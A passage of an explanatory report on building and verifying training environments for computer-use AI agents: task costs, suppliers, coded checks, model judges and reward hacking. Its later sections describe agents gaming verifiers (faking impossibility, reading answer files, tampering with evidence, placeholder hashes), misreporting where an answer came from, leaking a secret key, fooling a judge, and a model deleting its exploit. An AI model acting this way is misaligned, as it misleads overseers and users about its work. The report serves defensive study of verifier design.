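The price of $200 to $2,000 per task is consistent with the hours of work involved. Kan and colleagues put average pay at Mercor, a large supplier of expert labour, at just over $100 an hour, so this would pay for roughly 2 to 20 hours. The $300,000 figure is less certain because it comes from one person's account.

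Exclusive rights to an environment are expensive because the supplier gives up its other sales. Few laboratories can afford these environments, and Kourabi and Patel report that most suppliers have at most three customers. A supplier with three possible customers earns more from one exclusive sale than from three ordinary ones, so several laboratories may each pay for a separate copy of the same application.

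### Why cheap tasks can be expensive

Suppose a lab buys a $20,000 replica with 300 tasks and trains on all of them, and that computing costs $2,400 per task, as Mechanize estimates.

| | Tasks at $200 | Tasks at $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 300 tasks | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Training compute | $720,000 | $720,000 |
| Total | $800,000 | $1,340,000 |

Using tasks that cost ten times as much raises the total cost by only about two-thirds. The cheaper set of tasks is better value only if it contains at least 60% as many useful tasks as the expensive set. If computing were free, 13% would be enough.

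The $2,400 figure comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. They assumed that a rollout would soon average 500,000 tokens. At $15 per million tokens, the price customers then paid for Grok 4 output, each rollout costs $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts costs $480, and using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to spend $100 on a task and then thousands of dollars on training with it.

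Their company, Mechanize, sells expensive tasks, and the estimate is probably too high for short computer-use tasks. It extrapolates from long programming tasks, whereas agents average about 30 steps on the original OSWorld tasks, according to *OSWorld 2.0*. It also values computing at the price customers pay, on the grounds that a laboratory could have sold the same computing. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese report of a SemiAnalysis discussion, gives a gross margin of more than 85% for leading laboratories' sales of model access, so $2,400 of sales would cost less than $360 to provide. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the computing for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000, though a commenter there thought this too low.

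Labs can also test tasks before training on them. At $7.50 per rollout, 64 trial rollouts cost $480 per task. If these trials identified every useless task, the cheap set would be better value even with only about 30% of its tasks useful, compared with all of the tasks in the expensive set. But trials mainly identify tasks that the agent always fails or always passes. They don't reliably expose a verifier that rewards bad work, and training on a task with such a verifier both wastes money and teaches the agent to do the wrong thing.

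Erdil and colleagues predicted in August 2025 that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The prediction held for programming tasks, as Kan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that leading laboratories would pay more than $5,000 for a decent one. They also wrote that Mechanize expects an engineer earning over $400,000 a year to build one good task a week, which is about $8,000 in salary per task. These figures may not apply to computer-use tasks.

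### Who builds environments, and who pays for them

Many builders are small start-ups, and Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. Halluminate has nine employees. Shao reports that it raised $30 million in October 2026, and cites Wu as saying that it is profitable and sells to four of the five leading American labs with closed models. Stanciuc reports that Plato, which pays professionals to recreate their own jobs as simulations, raised $16 million the same month. Bespoke Labs had raised $40 million by July, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026).

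The large data-labelling companies have moved into the same business. Their main advantage is a workforce they can assign to a project quickly. Kan and colleagues estimate that Mercor, Surge and Handshake each have annualised revenue of more than $1 billion. Mercor's experts logged about 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, the equivalent of about 4,800 people working full time. Riley (2026) reports in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* that Mercor made the purchase in July, and that Deeptune had recreated hundreds of business applications in two years. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that environments had become the constraint on reinforcement learning, a claim that also supports his decision to buy Deeptune. Scale AI offers 1,000 office tasks that average more than 100 steps each, and 370 shorter ones in the style of OSWorld.

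Labs also build environments themselves, which avoids paying suppliers' margins and keeps their training priorities secret. Kan and colleagues report that Meta has gone furthest, assigning about 3,000 engineers to make tasks and environments full time and recording employees' screens, keystrokes and mouse movements as raw material.

Companies that own popular software have a further advantage. Google, for example, does not need a replica of Google Docs, and it can see how people use the real one. It has tightened its limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder for others to copy. Barber and Denain list several partnerships between other software owners and laboratories, including one between the biology software company Benchling and Anthropic. They think it likely that such partners often help build environments or tasks.

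Buyers are becoming more demanding. Huxiu reports that Chinese laboratories now measure how much purchased data improves a model's performance and blacklist suppliers whose data is messy. In China, one record of a user's behaviour costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430), and a complete recording of a piece of office work costs about 10,000 yuan.

Total spending on environments is uncertain because most reported figures also cover other data. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments of all kinds in the year from September 2025. 许 cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that laboratories' data budgets will exceed $10 billion in 2026. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to a Forbes report summarised in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S.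 Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, but nobody has published a separate figure for environments.

Laboratories spend far more on computing than on environments. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website replicas, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, almost ten times what it had discussed spending on environments in a year.

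## How does a program check that a task was done?

A coded check is a program that runs after a rollout, reads the state the agent left behind and compares it with what the task required. This can catch errors that a screenshot hides. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells but typed both words into one. The sheet looked almost right on screen, but a program reading the workbook would find the second cell empty.

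Coded checks take little compute to run and score the same result the same way every time, but it is hard to write one that accepts every correct result and nothing else.

### Where a program can read the state

Applications keep their state in different places. Wei and colleagues built 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, and their verifiers read the state through the following channels.

| Channel | What a program can read there | Main weakness |
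|---|---|---|
| Saved files | Documents, workbooks, images, projects | Misses anything the agent did not save |
| SQLite databases, single-file databases in which many programs keep their records | Browser history, bookmarks, photo tags | The layout can change with a new version |
| UNO, LibreOffice's programming interface | Cells, formulas and formatting in an open document | Works only with LibreOffice |
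| Browser debugging protocol | Open tabs, web addresses, page contents | Websites change their structure |
| D-Bus, which Linux programs use to exchange messages | Some settings and activity, such as whether a media player is playing | Many programs expose little this way |
| Accessibility data | Buttons, menus and fields on the screen | Some programs support it poorly |

The result of a check can depend on which channel the program reads. If an agent edits a spreadsheet but doesn't save it, the edit is visible through UNO but not in the file on disk. Wei and colleagues' system tries to save the work before checking it, but this could hide the agent's failure to save when the instruction asked for that.

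The verifiers have about 18 commands per application on average, such as one that reports whether a photo has a given tag. Each task combines about seven checks. Tasks share these commands, so about 580 commands are enough for all 1,000 tasks.

The simplest way to turn several checks into a reward is to give 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. Wei and colleagues instead use the fraction that pass, so an agent that passes six checks out of seven earns 0.86. The office benchmark in *UI-Mate*, a report by researchers at Tencent, also gives each check a weight:

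S = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here cᵢ is the score on check i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The Tencent researchers give the main business result more weight than a confirmation message. They also use gates, which withhold credit for one result until another is in place. For example, an agent might get no credit for a message announcing an interview unless the interview is in the calendar.

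### A check that goes wrong, and its repair

One of Wei and colleagues' tasks uses a workbook with 20 sales records. The agent must add a column of commission rates with a nested IF formula that gives 10% for sales above 20,000, 8% for sales of at least 10,000, and 5% otherwise. It must also calculate the commissions, add a summary sheet and save the workbook.

Suppose someone writes a naive check for the rates that looks only at the first record, in row 2, and requires exactly this formula:

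`=IF(C2>20000, 10%, IF(C2>=10000, 8%, 5%))`

The check rejects `=IF(C2<10000, 5%, IF(C2<=20000, 8%, 10%))`, even though it gives the same rate as the expected formula for every possible sale. It also accepts a workbook in which the agent filled in row 2 and left the other 19 rows empty.

The check could instead compare the resulting rates in all 20 rows and ignore the formulas. This fixes both errors but introduces others. An agent can now pass by typing in 20 numbers, although the task asked for a formula. It can also write `>=20000` where the task requires `>20000`. A sale of exactly 20,000 would then earn a commission of 2,000 instead of 1,600, but the check would detect the error only if one of the 20 records had that amount.

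A check that compares values can also mark correct work as wrong. Epoch AI observed agents editing spreadsheets with Python scripts, often using the openpyxl library. This library writes formulas into a workbook without calculating them, so a check that reads the stored results finds none until a spreadsheet program recalculates the file.

A sounder check would work as follows:

1. Open the saved workbook in LibreOffice and recalculate it.
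2. Confirm that all 20 rate cells contain a nested IF formula and give the right rates.
3. In a copy, replace some sales with 9,999, 10,000, 20,000 and 20,001, and confirm that the rates become 5%, 8%, 8% and 10%.
4. Confirm that the original sales records have not changed.

| Agent's workbook | Correct? | Exact formula in row 2 | Values in all rows | Repaired check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected formula in every row | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass |
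| Equivalent formula in every row | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Expected formula in row 2 only | No | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Typed numbers | No | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| `>=20000` in place of `>20000` | No | Fail | Pass, unless a sale is exactly 20,000 | Fail |

The checks that Wei and colleagues list for this task require an IF formula, and they test examples from all three tiers. They would catch most of these errors, though not necessarily the one at exactly 20,000.

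The repaired check also fails an agent that gets the right rates from a lookup table. This is correct because the instruction specifies a nested IF, but it would be a mistake if the instruction asked only for the right rates. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a check should test exactly what the task states.

### Testing the check itself

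The Tencent researchers set a minimum condition for every task they use in reinforcement learning. If E₀ is the starting state, E* is a reference end state in which the task is complete, and R is the reward, then:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

The naive formula check meets this condition despite its errors. It gives a reward of 0 at the start, when the rate cell is empty, and a reward of 1 for the author's own solution, which contains the expected formula. The same mistake can also appear in both the reference state and the check. An author who forgets the other 19 rows may leave them out of both, and the reference state will still get a reward of 1.

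To make shared mistakes less likely, the Tencent researchers have one AI agent prepare the reference state and another write the check without seeing how the first completed the task. Wang and colleagues divide the work the same way.

*UI-Mate* then tests each check on two more kinds of end state. A "hard negative" is a correct end state with a plausible error added, such as a deleted formula in row 14 for the commission task, and the check should reject it. An "alternative positive" is a different but equally correct end state, such as a workbook with an equivalent formula, and the check should accept it. The check gives a separate result for each requirement, so the researchers can see which part of the check is wrong.

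Rollouts by real agents expose further faults, such as when an application stores a valid result in an unexpected form. The repair may change the check, the set-up, the reference state or, if the goal is ambiguous, the instruction. The repaired task must pass all the earlier tests again, and the procedure reverses any repair that fixes one problem but creates another.

The Tencent researchers also tested each check in their benchmark of 100 office tasks. They ran it on end states they had altered, after deciding what score each one should get. Some of these states had a wrong value or lacked a necessary earlier step, and others had changes nobody had asked for. Human reviewers then compared the scores the checks gave several agents with what those agents had done.

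### How OpenComputer repairs its verifiers

Wei and colleagues have an AI agent write the verifiers. For each application, the agent lists what a program can inspect, picks a channel for each item, writes the commands, and tests them on the running application with correct and incorrect examples. These tests can contain the agent's wrong assumptions about the application, so a second stage uses real rollouts.

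In this stage, a strong computer-use agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks per application, and the system saves the resulting state. The coded check and a model judge then separately decide whether each requirement was met. If they disagree and the check appears to be wrong, an AI agent revises the check and runs it again on the same saved state. This agent has three attempts and may not change the task or the saved state.

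The coded check and the model judge disagreed on at least one requirement in 159 of 450 tasks. Wei and colleagues traced 76 of these cases to the coded check, so about 17% of all the tasks had a faulty check that had already passed its own tests. The AI agent repaired 68 of the 76: 47 at the first attempt, 15 at the second and 6 at the third.

In one case, an agent had to import three photos into the photo program darktable, give them star ratings and attach a new tag to each. It did all of this, but the check marked four of the ten requirements as failed, all of them about the tag. The check queried the database file `library.db` for tag names, but the installed version of darktable kept them in `data.db`. After the AI agent corrected the query, all ten requirements passed.

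Wei and colleagues also compared the checks with human verdicts on 120 rollouts. Agreement rose from 85.2% before the repairs to 94.1% afterwards. This matters because the repair process only brings the checks closer to a model's opinion, which could be wrong. The process also cannot find errors that the check and the model judge share. The process probably finds more false negatives than false positives, because a strong agent usually succeeds at easy tasks.

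### Errors in OSWorld's checks

People wrote OSWorld's checks by hand, and XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours reviewing them before the first release. AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems, and a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them. The lab concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined."

Many of the faulty checks rejected correct work. In one task, the agent had to join two CSV files (plain-text tables), but the instructions didn't specify what to do with the second header row, so several results were reasonable. In another, the agent had to double-space the first two paragraphs, and the check rejected some solutions because of the blank line between the paragraphs. The lab had also marked some possible tasks as impossible. For example, an agent could change the background in VS Code by installing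 an extension, which the task's author had not considered.

XLANG Lab mostly changed the checks and left the instructions alone, so that new scores would remain comparable with old ones. Some checks now accept any of several reference answers, ignore currency signs or allow a range of colours. These changes reduce false negatives, but too wide a tolerance can let wrong results pass.

Even after these repairs, Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks:

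- **Too strict:** a task asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires both times to be 12 p.m.
- **Too loose:** a user complains that the cells in a spreadsheet, set to 260% zoom, are too big and asks the agent to zoom out a little. The check accepts any lower zoom, including an unreadable 10%.
- **Wrong answer:** a task asks for a median price, and the reference answer is 24.93, while Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

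Dong and colleagues had two AI models and two groups of people review 57 rollouts that the corrected OSWorld had marked as failures. Eight were correct solutions, and another two came from broken tasks, including one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. So 17.5% of the failure verdicts were wrong, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 10% to 29%.

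The same study suggests that some results are easier to check than others. It found no wrong verdicts among 24 runs marked as failures in WorkArena, a benchmark whose checks read specific records in business software. In WebArena, where some checks compare written answers, 5 of 23 runs marked as failures were correct.

Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not find false positives. The loose checks Epoch AI found cause errors only when an agent produces a wrong result that satisfies them. An ordinary agent may never zoom out to 10%, but an agent in training tries many things and may learn to exploit a loose check.

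False negatives also distort training. Suppose two rollouts in a group of eight succeed and the check wrongly fails one of them. Under GRPO, the rejected success gets an advantage of −0.38 when it should get +1.73, so training discourages what the agent did right. If a check always rejects one valid method, training steers the agent away from it. If the agent knows no other method, the check marks every rollout as failed and the task looks too hard.

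### Long tasks and partial credit

All-or-nothing rewards become rare as tasks get longer. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* average 27 checkpoints. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it would pass all 27 in 25% of attempts. The best agent in the original tests completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned 54.8% of the available partial credit.

Partial credit helps GRPO because it distinguishes between failed rollouts. Even if no rollout finishes the task, one that passes 20 checkpoints gets a higher reward than one that passes 12, so the agent can still learn from them.

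But partial credit can also reward an agent for work it hasn't done. In one of Wei and colleagues' tasks, the agent arranges a piano piece for four instruments. The checks include whether the original file still exists and whether the piece still has four measures, and both are true before the agent starts. Such checks detect damage, but they also give some reward to an agent that does nothing, which breaks the Tencent researchers' condition for the starting state. GRPO cancels out credit that every rollout receives, but an idle agent could still score higher than one that makes a serious attempt and breaks something. Gates can prevent this by giving credit for an intact file only if the agent has also done some of the work.

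Wang and colleagues trained their agents with fractional rewards, while the Tencent researchers trained theirs with all-or-nothing rewards and gave partial credit only in evaluation. Both groups' agents improved substantially on OSWorld, but their models, tasks and training methods differed too much to tell which kind of reward works better.

Long tasks also make it harder to tell which actions deserve credit. In *UI-Mate*, failed rollouts tend to be longer because they involve more trial and error, and this gives them too much influence on training. Suppose one rollout succeeds in 20 turns and another fails after 60. The ordinary mean reward is 0.5, so each turn in the success gets +0.5 and each turn in the failure gets −0.5. The totals are +10 and −30. The Tencent researchers instead average the rewards over turns:

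μ = (20 × 1 + 60 × 0) / (20 + 60) = 0.25

Each turn in the success now gets +0.75 and each turn in the failure −0.25, so the totals are +15 and −15.

They can also have another AI model identify the steps that made progress or caused the failure, and give those steps more weight. This does not change the final reward. The method requires at least one successful rollout in the group, so it cannot help with a task the agent always fails.

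### Damage along the way

A check of the final state can miss harm the agent did along the way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards cannot distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence of actions that ends in the same state. For example, an agent could delete a document and recreate it with the right text. A check of the text alone would pass, even though the document's revision history is gone.

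A check of the final state can also miss damage that is still present, if nobody thought to test for it. *OSWorld 2.0* adds separate checks for side effects to some of its tasks. In one task, an agent uploaded a project to a code-hosting site but also published a secret access key that was in one of the files. In another, an agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB free, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

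A program can list every change made to a replica, but this is harder on a whole desktop, where other software constantly writes logs, caches and temporary files. Whoever writes the check has to decide which changes are harmless or list in advance the kinds of damage to look for.

### Results that depend on appearance

Some requirements concern how the result looks, and a program may not be able to check these from the application's data. In the diagram editor Draw.io, for instance, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to check whether the arrow appears to connect them as intended. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks from their benchmark for this reason. That small number is weak evidence of how common such work is, because they favoured tasks whose results a program could inspect.

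*OSWorld 2.0* uses a model judge for requirements of this kind, such as whether an edited image looks as requested or an e-mail suits its context. The judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions and is first tested on correct results and on wrong ones that resemble them. Its answers determine 11.53% of the benchmark's total score and at most half of the score for any task.

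## How do agents earn reward without doing the task?

In reward hacking, an agent exploits a difference between what the verifier tests and what the instruction asks for. An exploit may first appear by accident in one rollout in a hundred, and training can then make it the agent's usual behaviour.

### Hacks, honest mistakes and shortcuts

An agent can earn undeserved reward by making a mistake that the check doesn't catch, or through a reward hack. Suppose an agent adds up a column of expenses, overlooks a row, and passes because the check allows too wide a margin. The agent was attempting the task and would have made the same mistake under a stricter check. In a reward hack, the agent behaves as it does because the behaviour earns reward. It may have worked out how it is scored, or training may have reinforced a behaviour that happened to score well.

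Training can therefore turn a mistake into a hack. If skipping rows saves steps and the check doesn't detect it, the agent will skip rows more often, without any intention to cheat.

A legitimate shortcut completes the task in a way the task's author did not expect, such as using one keyboard command instead of several menus. Unlike a hack, it would still earn reward from a perfect verifier, meaning one that gives reward only when the agent has done everything the instruction asks.

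### When the agent writes a script instead

Suppose the instruction is to edit a document in an office program, and the agent changes the file with a Python script. Whether this is a hack depends on what the instruction requires.

One OSWorld task asks the agent to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. The task specifies only the result, so a script that produces it is a legitimate shortcut. Epoch AI estimates that agents can replace much of the clicking with scripts and terminal commands in about 30% of OSWorld's tasks, and that another 15% need only a terminal. OSWorld does not penalise agents for using scripts or the terminal.

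*Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes a case where the instruction specified the method. The agent was told to write an experiment in PsychoPy Coder, a script editor for psychologists. It opened the program, could not navigate it, and wrote the script from the terminal instead. The script worked and scored 87.5 out of 100, but a separate integrity check, which tests whether the agent used the intended software, set the score to zero.

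"In an office program" is more ambiguous, because it may describe how to edit the document or merely where the document is open. Most users care about the document, while a developer training an agent to use menus also cares about the method. That developer should state the requirement or remove the terminal, so that the agent isn't penalized for a sensible reading of the instruction. Using a script may also cause problems for a user who doesn't care about the method, because if the program still has the old version open, saving from there can overwrite the script's changes.

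In another case from Aggarwal and colleagues, the agent had to calculate a probability with a statistics program. It mistyped a number, and the program displayed 0.9999998. The agent reported 0.0307893, which was correct but had never appeared on the screen. This misleads the user about where the number came from. The run fails the perfect-verifier test because the instruction required the agent to calculate the answer with the program.

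### Four routes to undeserved reward

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, an AI system that reads a benchmark's code, looks for flaws and writes exploits. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. An earlier review, summarised in *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, found shortcuts or impossible tasks in seven of ten benchmarks. BenchJack's exploits show what an attacker with access to the code can do, which is more than most agents attempt without being prompted.

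The simplest way is to exploit loose checks. OSWorld rewards an agent for recognising its 30 impossible tasks, so an agent that declares every task impossible passes those 30 without trying. One fix required the agent to take some actions first, but BenchJack's exploit idled before giving up and still passed 29 tasks. In WebArena, some checks only look for the correct answer somewhere in the agent's reply, so a reply listing many possible answers can pass. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports the same weakness in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where agents can also pass some tasks by doing nothing.

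Agents can also find the answers without doing the task. WebArena kept its reference answers in files that the agent's browser could open, and BenchJack used them to pass all 812 tasks. Sometimes the task description reveals the answer. Aggarwal and colleagues asked an agent to use data from a psychology experiment to identify a participant that was a bot. The description mentioned the bot's ID, and the agent wrote that ID into its script without analysing the data. OSWorld's reference files are available online, though Epoch AI knew of no agent that had downloaded them.

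A third way is to change the evidence the verifier checks. OSWorld's verifier runs outside the virtual machine but reads files and settings inside it, where the agent can alter them. For some tasks, it read both the agent's result and the expected result from inside the machine, so an agent could make the two match without doing the work. Aggarwal and colleagues saw a milder, unprompted case in a digital forensics task. The agent had to report each suspicious file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. It carried out the investigation but entered the same placeholder hash for nearly every file, although the program displayed the real ones. It scored 87.5 before the integrity check.

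The fourth route is to reach the right state destructively, as when an agent deletes a document and recreates its text. Wang and colleagues, who built CUA-GYM, do not report an agent doing this, but their rewards would miss it because they depend only on the final state:

if s_clean = s_destructive, then r(s_clean) = r(s_destructive)

Checking the same state more carefully cannot help, because the verifier needs a record of what the agent did, such as the trajectory or the document's revision history. Training may even reinforce the destructive method, because rollouts have a step limit. If recreating a document takes fewer steps than editing it, the agent will finish in time more often and earn more reward.

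Reported rates of unprompted hacking vary widely. According to the BenchJack paper, the evaluation group METR saw OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet use programming tricks to hack in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Aggarwal and colleagues' figures imply confirmed violations in about 1% of Gemini 3 Flash's high-scoring rollouts. Barber and Denain wrote in early 2026 that models had become better at not hacking over the previous year.

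### How a rare exploit takes over

An agent can learn to rely on an exploit even if it initially tries it in only 1% of rollouts. Suppose the exploit always earns full reward and honest attempts succeed 5% of the time. In 10,000 rollouts, 100 use the exploit and all earn reward, while 9,900 are honest and 495 earn reward. Honest work accounts for 83% of the rewarded rollouts, but the exploit can still become more common with training because each attempt at it is far more likely to earn reward.

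But GRPO compares each reward with the mean, which is 0.0595 here. The standard deviation is 0.237, so a rewarded rollout gets an advantage of +3.98 and a failure gets −0.25. The averages for the two behaviours are:

- Exploit: +3.98
- Honest attempt: 0.05 × 3.98 + 0.95 × (−0.25) = −0.04

Training makes the exploit much more likely and honest attempts, as a group, slightly less likely. Even a rare behaviour becomes more likely if its average reward is above the mean for all attempts. An exploit that worked only 3% of the time would become less likely because its average reward would be below that mean.

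The exploit can spread quickly. In a simple model, after each round of training, the agent reproduces the mix of behaviours in its rewarded rollouts. The odds that it uses the exploit then multiply by the exploit's success rate divided by the honest success rate. If the exploit always succeeds and honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, the odds multiply by 20 each round.

| | Exploit's share if honest attempts succeed 5% of the time | Exploit's share if they succeed 50% of the time |
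|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% |
| After 1 round | 17% | 2% |
| After 2 rounds | 80% | 4% |
| After 3 rounds | 99% | 7% |

Real training moves in smaller steps, and successful honest rollouts also make the agent better at the task, an effect this model leaves out. The outcome depends on whether honest work becomes reliable before the exploit becomes common. The exploit often has the advantage, because the same few actions may work on many tasks. Most of the flaws BenchJack found affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark.

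Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to exploits, although agents can also learn the most from them. If honest attempts never succeed but 1% of rollouts use an exploit, the task looks hard but learnable. A developer who runs 128 trial rollouts has a 72% chance of seeing at least one success and may keep the task. Every reward it gives in training will then reinforce the exploit.

Agents have discovered exploits during training. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned to fool the model judge in its verifier, which the researchers stopped by adding another check.

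### Defences and their limits

Isolating the verifier removes the most general exploits. The BenchJack researchers recommend running it outside the agent's machine, keeping reference answers out of the agent's reach, and giving the agent only the permissions it needs. They also had an AI agent patch the benchmarks. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Many of the others ran the agent and the verifier in the same place, and fixing that requires a redesign. After three rounds of patches, BenchJack could find no more exploits in OSWorld and WebArena. Other attackers still might, because a computer-use verifier always has to read something the agent could have changed.

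Hiding the check also helps. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) tested whether three leading models could find exploits in terminal tasks without seeing the verifier's code. They found exploits in 22% of 1,860 tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. BenchJack, which could read the code, had an exploit for nearly all of Terminal-Bench. In training, however, every reward gives the agent information about the hidden check, so hiding it protects less over thousands of rollouts.

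Developers can catch some flaws before training. The BenchJack paper suggests running an agent that does nothing and investigating any task on which it scores above zero. This test is not enough for OSWorld's impossible tasks, which an agent can pass by giving up. Wang and colleagues scan the code of each CUA-GYM check for known faults, such as giving credit because a file exists without examining its contents. They also have separate AI agents write the check and prepare the solution. They say these measures reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because a check can still be too loose or test for something that only tends to accompany success.

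Gym-Anything's integrity checklist looks at the method as well as the result. A model reviews the trajectory and asks whether the agent:

1. used the intended software;
2. reached the required state through the software's own interface, without editing its files directly;
3. avoided exploiting anything in the environment that let it skip the work.

Any violation sets the score to zero. Among Gemini 3 Flash's rollouts that scored above 75, the checklist flagged 21, and Aggarwal and colleagues confirmed 15 as violations. None of the 15 had a perfect score, so they would have failed anyway under all-or-nothing grading. The three flagged rollouts with perfect scores were false alarms. The checklist matters more if training uses partial credit, because without it the PsychoPy rollout would earn 0.875.

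Aggarwal and colleagues reviewed only the flagged rollouts, so their figures do not show how many violations the checklist missed. Its three rules also leave gaps, since an agent can delete a document in the intended program and retype it there without breaking any of them.

People can also review trajectories, preferably those with high rewards. In the example above, 17% of rewarded rollouts use the exploit, so a reviewer who reads ten of them has an 84% chance of seeing it, compared with 10% for ten chosen at random from all rollouts. The reviewer still has to recognise the exploit, and the record must be stored where the agent can't alter or delete it. The BenchJack paper cites an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it.

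*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known opportunities to cheat and checks automatically whether the agent takes them, rather than relying on a reviewer's judgement. For example, an environment may contain a hidden solution file and record whether the agent opens it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the method to terminal tasks. The method reliably measures how often an agent takes the planted opportunities, but it cannot detect exploits that the designers did not plan.

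Developers can also compare the training reward with results on separate tests. If the reward rises while the test score stalls or falls, the agent may be learning to satisfy the verifier without getting better at the tasks. Wang and colleagues saw no such divergence when they trained on CUA-GYM and tested on OSWorld. This is some evidence against widespread hacking, but CUA-GYM and OSWorld both mainly check the final state, so an agent could raise both scores through destructive actions that the checks miss.

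## How does a model judge an agent's work?

A model judge is an AI model that reads the instruction, examines evidence from the rollout and decides whether the agent succeeded. Simple judges look at one screenshot. More elaborate ones write a marking scheme and search the whole rollout, and some operate the software themselves to find what the screenshots don't show.

### Why use a model?

One model can judge an agent's work in many applications. Sumyk and Kosovan wrote training tasks for 42 applications on each of macOS, Windows and Linux. They used the same model to judge the agent's work on every task, without writing code for any application.

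A judge can also grade tasks whose result is easy to see but hard to specify. One task in Sumyk and Kosovan's *Are We Done Yet?* (2025) is to filter Apple's App Store for free apps and open the first result. A person can see on the screen whether this worked, but a coded check would have to look up which app the store listed first at that moment. On live websites, a judge may be the only way to grade tasks automatically.

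Checking a task is often easier than doing it. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of buying a book. The agent has to find the book, order it and pay, while the judge only has to look at the order page. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 played both roles on OSWorld, it took 28.5 steps on average to attempt a task and 17.4 to check one. The advantage shrinks when the result is hard to confirm. To verify a total, for example, a judge may have to find the numbers and add them up again.

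### Judging the last screenshot

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, built two early judges for agents that use websites and phones. In most of their experiments, the judge received the instruction, a list of the agent's actions and the last screenshot. In the first design, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the second, one model described the screenshot, and a text-only model used the description to give a verdict. The second design can run cheaply on open models, and developers can read the description to see where a wrong verdict came from.

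But the description may leave out a detail needed to judge the agent's work. Pan and colleagues therefore trained the model that writes the descriptions on 1,263 screenshots with detailed descriptions, which GPT-4V drafted and people corrected. They also hid the instruction from this model because, when given the task, it was more likely to describe things that would have been relevant but weren't on the page.

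Sumyk and Kosovan give their judge only the instruction and the last screenshot. The judge never reads the agent's account of its own work, so a false account cannot mislead it. It answers "done" or "not done" and gives a short reason. If the answer is "not done", their 2025 system sends the reason back to the agent, which continues from where it stopped. Their later work uses the verdict as the reward for reinforcement learning.

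The last screenshot often leaves out something that matters, such as whether the agent saved its work. Pan and colleagues found in early tests that adding previous screenshots did not help, probably because models at the time handled long inputs poorly. Later judges use previous screenshots much more.

### Judging the whole trajectory

The judge in WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites, receives the agent's screenshots and final answer, but not the list of actions. By default, it receives at most the 30 most recent screenshots. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a long trajectory can overload this kind of judge with images, most of them irrelevant, and that the judge may accept claims the agent invented in its answer.

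WebJudge, built by Xue, Qi and colleagues, first lists the key points of the task, such as the area and rating a user wants for a restaurant. Next, a model summarises each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. WebJudge then judges the trajectory using the screenshots that reach a set threshold, the key points and the list of actions. The rating step needs one model call per screenshot, so long trajectories require many calls. Xue, Qi and colleagues trained a small model for this step, which leaves only two calls to a large model per trajectory. The judge in *AgentSynth* (2025) works similarly but also estimates what percentage of the task the agent completed.

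WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer. This protects it from invented claims, but it also cannot detect when the agent finds the right information and fails to pass it on. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to list the neighbourhood maps of Brooklyn on a transit authority's website. The agent reached the right page and extracted the names of the maps, but never gave the user the list. A human reviewer also gave it too much credit at first.

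The agent's reasoning can also mislead the judge. When Cui and colleagues gave the agent's text and actions to a judge that had previously seen only screenshots, the judge became slightly more accurate about a strong agent and less accurate about a weak one. They attribute this to false statements in the weak agent's reasoning.

### Rubrics and the Universal Verifier

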